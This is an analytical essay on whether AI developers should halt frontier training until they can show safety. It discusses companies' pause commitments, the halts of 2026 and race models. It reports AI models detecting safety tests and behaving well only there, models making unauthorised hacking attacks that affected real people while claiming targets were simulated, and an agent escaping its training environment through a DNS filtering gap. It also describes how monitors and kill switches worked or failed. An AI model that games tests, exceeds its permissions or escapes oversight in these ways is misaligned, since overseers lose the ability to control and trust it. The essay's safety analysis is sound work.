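A developer could fall back on testing how a model behaves, but recent models often suspect that they are in a test. In one AISI test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96 percent of runs. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that considers the possibility may not conclude that it is true, and a well-behaved model might consider it just as often as a scheming one. But if both suspect a test, good behaviour in it would look the same from either model.

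Suppose a scheming model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. One test then catches it at most 10 percent of the time, so a clean result favours safety by only about 1.1 to 1 and lowers a 3 percent chance of scheming to 2.7 percent. If the model's chances of recognising each test were independent, 24 clean results would together reach the required 12 to 1, but the twenty-fourth would add almost no evidence if all the tests shared some feature that let the model recognise them.

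A model's ability to recognise tests can also make its bad behaviour hard to interpret. In July 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. A possible excuse is that the model believed the people were part of the exercise.

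*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this excuse by recreating the exercise in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less of it. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that believes whatever makes its task easier is dangerous even if the belief is sincere.

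XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. A safety case can use the improvement as evidence only if it came from training.

In the tests described in OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra, the model was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than Sol in simulated hacking exercises. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve on average and get worse in a particular situation. For catastrophic risk, the worst situations matter more than the average,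 and no developer has a complete list of them.

### What the developers themselves conclude

Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The statement carries weight because he leads research at one of the companies concerned, but it is only about speed and the near future. He does not call current models too dangerous to use.

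Pachocki's reasons go beyond monitoring. Developers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and he thinks they are unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI. They therefore have to test their alignment methods by experiment. His example is the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents respected a limit on manipulating people but ignored the spirit of their other training.

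Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but he considers current models low-risk. Most of the danger in his estimate comes from systems that do not exist yet. The estimate is a personal judgement about the whole industry, and it is more than forty times the 0.25 percent that Greenblatt thought should ideally be the limit for all companies together.

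Anthropic's assessments of its models are more reassuring, but they show the same difficulty. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the capability threshold at which its policy required a full argument about misalignment. That threshold concerns the ability to automate the work of a junior AI researcher. The company admitted that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work or its users' work, and judged that risk very low but not negligible. Its newer Risk Reports, which its policy requires, are meant to quantify risk across all its deployed models. "Very low" can be an honest summary of the evidence, but it is too imprecise to compare with a limit of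 0.25 percent.

### Whether it follows that everyone must stop

No developer can currently show that a much more capable model would stay within a limit as strict as Greenblatt's. The conclusion that all of them must stop also depends on that limit being right. At a limit of 5 percent, a developer with a well-supported estimate of 3 percent could go ahead. Greenblatt thought a case for 5 percent was more achievable, although it would probably still need security against major governments.

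A model may also be safe even if no one can show that it is. Suppose one in five new models is scheming, and developers using the best available evidence cannot distinguish those models from the rest well enough to meet the limit. A conditional halt would then stop four harmless models for every dangerous one. That is reasonable if a catastrophe would be far worse than losing four useful models, but people who want a halt should admit that it would stop harmless models too.

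A halt also has to give developers a way to obtain the missing evidence. Pachocki argues that alignment has usually advanced together with AI in general. His example is chain-of-thought monitoring, which depended on the invention of models that reason in writing. If he is right, a halt on all frontier research could last indefinitely. But many of the open questions concern models that already exist. Researchers do not need a larger model to study whether training restores monitorability, how to build tests that models do not recognise as tests, or how to combine written reasoning with signals from inside the network. This is a reason to stop the next increase in capability but let safety research on current models continue.

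Pachocki's strongest reason for training smarter models quickly is defence against other AI. Models can already break into many computer systems, and the same abilities can help secure them. He says there is only a short time to do this with the best models now available. That is a good reason to keep using current models for defence, but it supports building successors only if they would add more protection than danger.

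The case for current models is stronger because some arguments that they are unable to cause harm may still work. Those arguments no longer cover biological weapons or, in Astra's case, hacking, so developers have to rely on safeguards against those dangers. It is easier to argue that current models could not take lasting control of the world's infrastructure against human opposition. AISI's monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and models still struggle to control their reasoning over long stretches, so a plan that takes weeks would probably leave traces.

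That argument becomes weaker with each generation. The length of the problems that models can solve without writing anything down grew from about 6 minutes to about 40, and another increase by the same factor would take it past four hours. For a successor, the developer would have to rely more on arguments from monitoring, which better pre-training tends to weaken, or from tests of the model's aims, which the model may recognise as tests. The developer would also need those arguments before training began, when nobody knows whether the run will produce a model for which the inability argument fails.

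## What companies have promised and what they have done

Several developers promised, well before the danger was close, to stop if their safeguards fell behind their models. They set the terms themselves and could change them. The terms began to matter in 2026, and what the companies did next is the best evidence so far of how a developer behaves when it cannot show that its next system is safe.

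### Anthropic's pledge and its exceptions

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs. Anthropic later explained that it had specified the safeguards for level 3 in detail but deliberately left those for level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it understood the models better. The company also promised to have the tests for each level ready by the time it developed models of the level below.

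The first version had a narrow emergency exception, meant for cases such as a reckless rogue state. A commercial rival that was merely careless would not have qualified. Anthropic promised to consult governments before using the exception and to make its case publicly as far as possible.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 15 October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but a footnote added a much wider exception. Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the overall risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

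Anthropic loosened other terms too. In 2024 it admitted that its latest evaluations had come three days late and that some lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to prepare each level's tests in advance. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that level 3 security had to stop, and it activated its level 3 safeguards the same month.

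Anthropic gave a reason for each change. On insiders, it argued that the biological attacks it feared at level 3 were more likely to come from many people bypassing a public model's safeguards than from theft by staff. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company relaxed a rule because the rule was wrong or because the company was about to break it.

The pledge did affect what Anthropic built. To meet its level 3 standard, the company developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version, and some companies built similar filters.

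### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Its reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

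In its announcement, Anthropic also gave more practical reasons, including that its tests did not settle whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

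Another reason was that one company might find it impossible to put the safeguards for higher levels in place alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible". The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so its help was unlikely to come soon. Anthropic says it could have defined levels 4 and 5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

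A conditional halt is meant for cases where test results are ambiguous. At level 3, Anthropic had responded to such results cautiously, adding the safeguards without waiting for proof that it needed them, and the burden was manageable. At higher levels, the same caution might have meant stopping. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model could automate a junior researcher's work. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise just as keeping it was likely to become difficult, though the timing does not prove a motive.

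The two lists differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that neither its employees, including the chief executive, nor even attackers backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. If regulators enforced this recommendation, it would be close to a conditional halt for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan for the same stage lists work such as ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour.

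The rewrite did add some openness. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Normally the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, must approve the report too. Outsiders can therefore learn when Anthropic is going ahead with a model it considers dangerous, a step the 2023 policy would not have allowed.

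### Promises that depend on rivals

All that remains of Anthropic's duty to stop is three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The most recent wording is in an appendix to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July.

The first two apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for up to five times what they cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks set to accelerate further. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI tools. So a company could rely on AI for most of its research without reaching the threshold.

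The first commitment applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

While Anthropic has a significant lead, it must halt under certain conditions, and it judges for itself whether they are met. But waiting shortens the lead. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and considers any lead over three months significant. If its rivals keep working at the same speed, its duty to wait ends after about five months, and it is then allowed to proceed even if it has no argument that its systems are safe.

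The duty may also never take effect, because doubt about competitors counts in favour of going ahead. Suppose Anthropic has four serious rivals and is 90 percent sure that any given one will not soon have a comparable model. If those chances are independent, the probability that none of the four will soon have one is only 66 percent, which is hardly clear evidence.

Under the second commitment, Anthropic will delay until its precautions match its competitors' if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot make that argument. It probably could not apply today, since no developer can yet make such an argument convincingly for a much more capable system.

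The third applies when a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but "will not necessarily delay".

None of the three commitments requires Anthropic to stop in a close race with at least one careless competitor, although the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest then. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments do not cover, and version 3.1 made explicit that it is free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is without a policy.

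### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word, which could mean that it trained a model while its own rules forbade doing so. The policy's history does not establish this. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it published each new version with a record of the changes.

The accusation is stronger when made on behalf of people who relied on the pledge. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice, and that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which one. The promise to pause was one of the company's best-known practices. Anyone who took a job there because of it made a hard-to-reverse decision based on a commitment that Anthropic could withdraw.

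Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied that the old rule distorted incentives. He argued that in a field that changes this fast, a rigid promise can commit a company to measures that do little for safety, and staff then work on satisfying the wording. He wants it to be hard to weaken a good policy for bad reasons, without making every policy change hard. Anthropic's remark that it could have made levels 4 and 5 easy to meet illustrates the problem. When crossing a threshold can halt the company, the people who define the threshold have a reason to set it high.

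This is a good argument against fixing a detailed list of safeguards years in advance, but it does not explain why Anthropic also dropped the duty to stop. Version 3.0 replaced the lists with a flexible standard, which was to make a strong argument for safety, and Anthropic could have promised to wait until it met that standard. It cited competition as its reason for not doing so. Karnofsky's concern about incentives also applies to any rule under which a company interprets its own tests. An outside judge would reduce that problem while keeping the duty to stop.

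### The Seoul commitments and OpenAI's charter

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later, and twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

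As written, this promise is stronger than anything in Anthropic's current policy, because it covers development as well as deployment and has no exception for reckless rivals. Anthropic signed it, and its refusal to commit unilaterally is hard to reconcile with the plainest reading of the text. However, each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can define an intolerable risk as one well above the risks its competitors already impose. The signatories also did not agree on what a company should do if it cannot tell whether a model is above the threshold, and nobody can penalise a company that ignores the commitments.

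OpenAI had made a very different promise in its 2018 charter. It feared a race that left no time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Artificial general intelligence means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

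This clause would apply when OpenAI was behind, while Anthropic's first commitment applies when Anthropic is ahead, so in principle the two are compatible. If Anthropic had a clear lead and OpenAI considered it careful, Anthropic would wait for a strong safety argument and OpenAI would stop competing with it. But OpenAI's promise to help a rival has little effect unless OpenAI concedes that the rival is ahead and deserves to be. The two companies still compete hard, and their leaders have each warned that the technology may be very close.

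### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's more practical promise was its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. It tracks abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well. The original version let OpenAI keep developing a model only if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to High or below. The April 2025 revision required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, and it would decide itself what was sufficient.

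The 2025 revision also allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which covered a rival that was merely about to cross a threshold. Even so, under OpenAI's clause the least careful company could weaken everyone's safeguards, as long as the others stayed slightly more protective.

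On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It did not wait until it was certain, so on this point it treated doubt the same way a conditional halt would.

OpenAI paused less than its framework's wording suggests. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed the company to pausing model development at the Critical level. OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and it announced steps to let the model's development continue securely. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a slowdown. Arguably, OpenAI met the condition for continuing as soon as it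 specified the new controls. If so, the framework's strictest rule required very little of the company once it had a plan.

Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, because the growing danger called for an approach that went beyond it. The revision may not weaken the rules. The framework mainly covered particular abilities and what to do before release, while the July attack came from models that were still being tested. The safety-case guidelines in September and the separate safeguards for research and deployment in November filled part of that gap. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their main safety promises in the same year, when the strictest terms were starting to matter.

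### The halts of 2026

| Halt | Trigger | Activity stopped | Length | Who decided | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Attack on Hugging Face | Use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Short for some work, weeks for the rest | OpenAI | Review of each workload under new controls |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra possibly Critical | Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Much of it still paused on 18 August | OpenAI | Meeting those requirements |
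| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The attack and the Astra results | Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | OpenAI | Tougher test environments and wider monitoring (no published pass mark) |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Open-ended | OpenAI | More evidence of alignment (amount unstated) |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model's escape from its test environment | Training, evaluation and tool use of the newest models | Eleven days | OpenAI | Confidence in additional safeguards |
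| OpenAI, announced 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of that model | Open-ended | OpenAI | OpenAI's own standard for release |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety and security |
| Anthropic, trial announced 30 November | A significantly more powerful new model | Use of that model to help build others | 14 days | Anthropic | End of the period |

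The Hugging Face attack led to the first of these stops. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion when it happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Once it found out, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one.

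OpenAI's reasons for the August pause are less clear. Its announcement named both the attack and the Astra results, but the company told reporters, including Fortune's, that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. The pause was the first time OpenAI had halted part of its development over safety. Under the new rules, when a highest-priority alert is raised about an activity, staff are expected to pause that activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

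OpenAI's September pause began after an agent found a way out of a restricted training environment. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 based on OpenAI's account, the agent was working on information-retrieval tasks and first tried to reach a search engine directly. When that failed, it used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to contact a public chatbot outside the environment. The training already penalised this kind of escape. OpenAI decided to begin a new run with more work on alignment rather than restart the old one.

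Some reports connected the pause to agents' behaviour towards government websites, which OpenAI had also disclosed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* does so in its headline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's incident report, which is better evidence, ties the pause to the escape of 20 September.

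Anthropic's delay was different because no accident preceded it. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The company planned to use the time to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

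This is the only halt in the table that stopped pre-training before it began. It is also close to a conditional halt in form, because Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model*). But that wording does not commit Anthropic to an extension. None of the commitments in Anthropic's policy appears to have required the delay, and none would stop the company from ending it in January whatever it had learned.

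The 14-day wait is a shorter trial of the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei suggests for the law. Two weeks is enough to run a set of tests and read the results, but probably too short for a new method of testing or for outsiders to examine a model they have never seen.

### What carried on

Headlines and summaries often made these halts sound larger than they were. The summary line of Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, refers to pausing "frontier training efforts", but the two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on certain models, and smaller-scale training continued. The Otago Daily Times (2026) ran the headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported a delay. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent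 at finishing tasks and "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests that the company expected to fix the fault.

ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface worked as usual throughout the September pause. Anthropic's current models also stayed available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The delay applied to one model's pre-training, not to all of the company's research and development (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The other accounts of the essay do not mention this as a separate step.

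In October Amodei defended Anthropic's record by pointing out that it had held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin 2026, in *I take responsibility*). The delay probably cost the company revenue, and it kept a dangerous tool from the public. But delaying a release does not limit a company's own use of the model. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but says that at other times it does not, or has no real choice.

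The companies also did not stop together. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic, citing a 186-page risk report, considered a pause unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. It took this position days before OpenAI announced its August pause. Anthropic did, however, freeze the settings of some reinforcement learning environments and pause inessential training after its own models escaped from tests, according to 北京商报. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of both companies in August that "neither is stopping".

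### The cost of stopping and the decision to restart

These cases show that a leading developer can stop some of its work while its competitors carry on. OpenAI did so more than once, and later released Astra. It reported high costs and research delays, and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. It also abandoned the run that had produced the September escape. Only the company knows the full cost, but a competitor that wanted to look careful could have done so for less.

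Anthropic's delay does not seem to have hurt its share price. The company had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and the price rose by about 7 percent when it announced the delay eleven days later. Investors may have considered a six-week delay trivial, or seen caution as a sign of strength. We cannot infer from one morning's trading how they would react to a year-long halt, but the rise makes it harder for a company to argue that shareholders would punish any delay.

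The record on restarts is less reassuring. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning in August after strengthening its test environments, and about a month later a model got out through a gap in the filtering. The new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, whereas OpenAI had missed the July attack while it was happening. According to TechSpot's headline, a kill switch also failed. In November OpenAI said it could now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The August pause had therefore made escapes easier to notice without reliably preventing them, and OpenAI had judged that good enough to resume.

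An outside judge might have made the same mistake, since nobody had found the gap. But a judge would have needed a standard to apply, and OpenAI published none. It said in September that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". One new safeguard would be enough to meet that condition, provided OpenAI felt confident. Anthropic's condition, that it must be satisfied with its own progress, is no easier for an outsider to check. Both companies have since given outside evaluators more access, but neither has given them the power to keep a halt in place.

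Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A company in that position gains if its rivals slow down too. The call may still have been sincere, and Anthropic did later delay its own next model. But the company is a poor judge of how long a delay should last, because its executives can calculate what each extra week costs but can only estimate how much it reduces the risk.

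Most of the halts lasted for days or weeks because they dealt with faults that engineers could find and repair, such as an open network connection or a gap in monitoring. By contrast, nobody knows how long it would take to show that a much more capable model is not hiding its aims. OpenAI's hold on its largest reinforcement learning run was the only halt explicitly meant to last until there was evidence of that kind, and the company did not say how much evidence it would need to end the hold.

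## The objection that rivals will not stop

A company that refused to train its next model until it had evidence about the model's aims might wait for years, while its competitors kept working. Many people who take catastrophic risk seriously think the wait would make the world less safe. They argue as follows:

1. If one company stops, its rivals will continue.
2. Those rivals are less careful than the company that stopped.
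3. By stopping, the company loses its influence on the industry and its ability to do safety research.
4. Stopping therefore raises the total risk.

Anthropic used this argument when it withdrew its promise to pause. It described a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each party gains by refusing. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), responsible developers that paused alone would "lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) conceded that one lab could pause immediately, but predicted that this would mainly change "who the front-runner is".

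Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, would apply even if Anthropic had no rivals. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it.

### How far ahead the leaders are

The leading American companies are close together. In the latest ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47.

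Earlier measurements had put China much closer to the US. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of a 6 percent gap in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In early October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. Kimi's score in the latest ranking is 28 percent below Fable's.

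Much of that jump comes from a change in the test. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis added real software engineering tasks, scientific research tasks and more non-public questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version. 祁, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the new test shows a gap that older tests missed, because it gives more weight to long, difficult work. The ability to do such work also matters most for hacking and for automating AI research, so the larger gap is probably the more relevant one here.

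A gap in scores does not translate directly into a gap in time. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says Chinese models may lag by up to nine months. If Anthropic stopped and everyone else kept going, OpenAI and Google would probably pass it long before any Chinese company did.

The premise that rivals will continue is well supported, but the fear that an authoritarian state would take the lead adds little to the case against one company stopping. If Anthropic stopped alone, the new leader would almost certainly be another American company. The fear is relevant only if all the leading American companies stop, or if Anthropic's absence would slow the others down.

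Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, it is unclear why the United States would still control it. A Chinese lead could still be harmful, but anyone who uses that danger to justify a serious risk of catastrophe should explain how the lead would cause the harm.

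### Whether the careful company is the one that stops

The objection also holds only if the company that stops is safer than those that overtake it. Felstead (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should continue. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, at least two of them are wrong.

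The events of 2026 do not show which company is right. OpenAI's agents carried out the most serious known attack, but OpenAI was also the first to pause some of its training. Anthropic delayed a model even though no accident had prompted it to, but its Mythos 5 made more unauthorised attacks in simulations than other companies' models. Amodei wants every company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. A company's good intentions are also weak evidence of safety when nobody knows how to align its models reliably.

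If the company that stops is about as dangerous as its rivals, stopping might reduce the risk even if the rivals continue. There would be one fewer company whose models could escape or whose weights could be stolen, and one fewer competitor pushing the others to hurry.

### What the company would lose

Amodei says Anthropic influences other companies through a "race to the top", in which they copy its responsible practices to compete for staff. This works best for the leader, but Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. He also acknowledges that staying ahead speeds up the whole field, so a company considering a halt has to weigh the influence it would lose against the acceleration it would no longer cause.

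Safety research needs capable models, but a company that stops training still has the ones it has built. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He was arguing for a slowdown by the whole industry, but a single company that stopped could do the same research.

Results from old models would gradually become less useful, though. A monitoring method perfected on older models might fail on one like GPT-6 Astra, which can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A company that had stopped would eventually need access to its rivals' models to keep its research relevant. The UK AI Security Institute already studies frontier models without training any, but it depends on developers to provide them. A company that no longer sold competitive products might also struggle to pay for the research. The loss would therefore be fairly small in a halt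 of several months but would matter in one of several years.

### Why every company can make the same argument

The objection counts only a company's marginal risk. Suppose that three companies can each build a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that if any one of them refuses, another will build it just as soon. One company's refusal would change nothing, so each company's marginal risk is zero. The three marginal risks add up to zero, even though the companies together create a 20 percent risk that would disappear if all three refused.

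A company can also underestimate its own marginal risk because a low estimate suits it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, support Anthropic's rewritten policy overall and accept that the collective action problem is real. But they point out that if Anthropic had kept the old pledge and relied on its exception for reckless rivals, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A company that continues because its rivals are careless can therefore encourage more carelessness among them.

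### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of competition. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

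A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

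*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

so the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

When all capabilities are public, the result depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, *Δ*. The leader can maintain a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were more careful than that, the runner-up would gain by dropping enough precautions to overtake it. Even the best team therefore has to take risks when its lead is narrow.

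The formulas give these risks of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1 and *μ* is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner of a larger race is less likely to be weak. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. In the table's example, halving it lowers the risk for five fully informed teams from 67 to 45 percent.

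The finding about knowledge complicates AI policy, because every company can see from public rankings how close its rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder. One possible response is to have inspectors confirm that a company has stopped without revealing how capable its models are.

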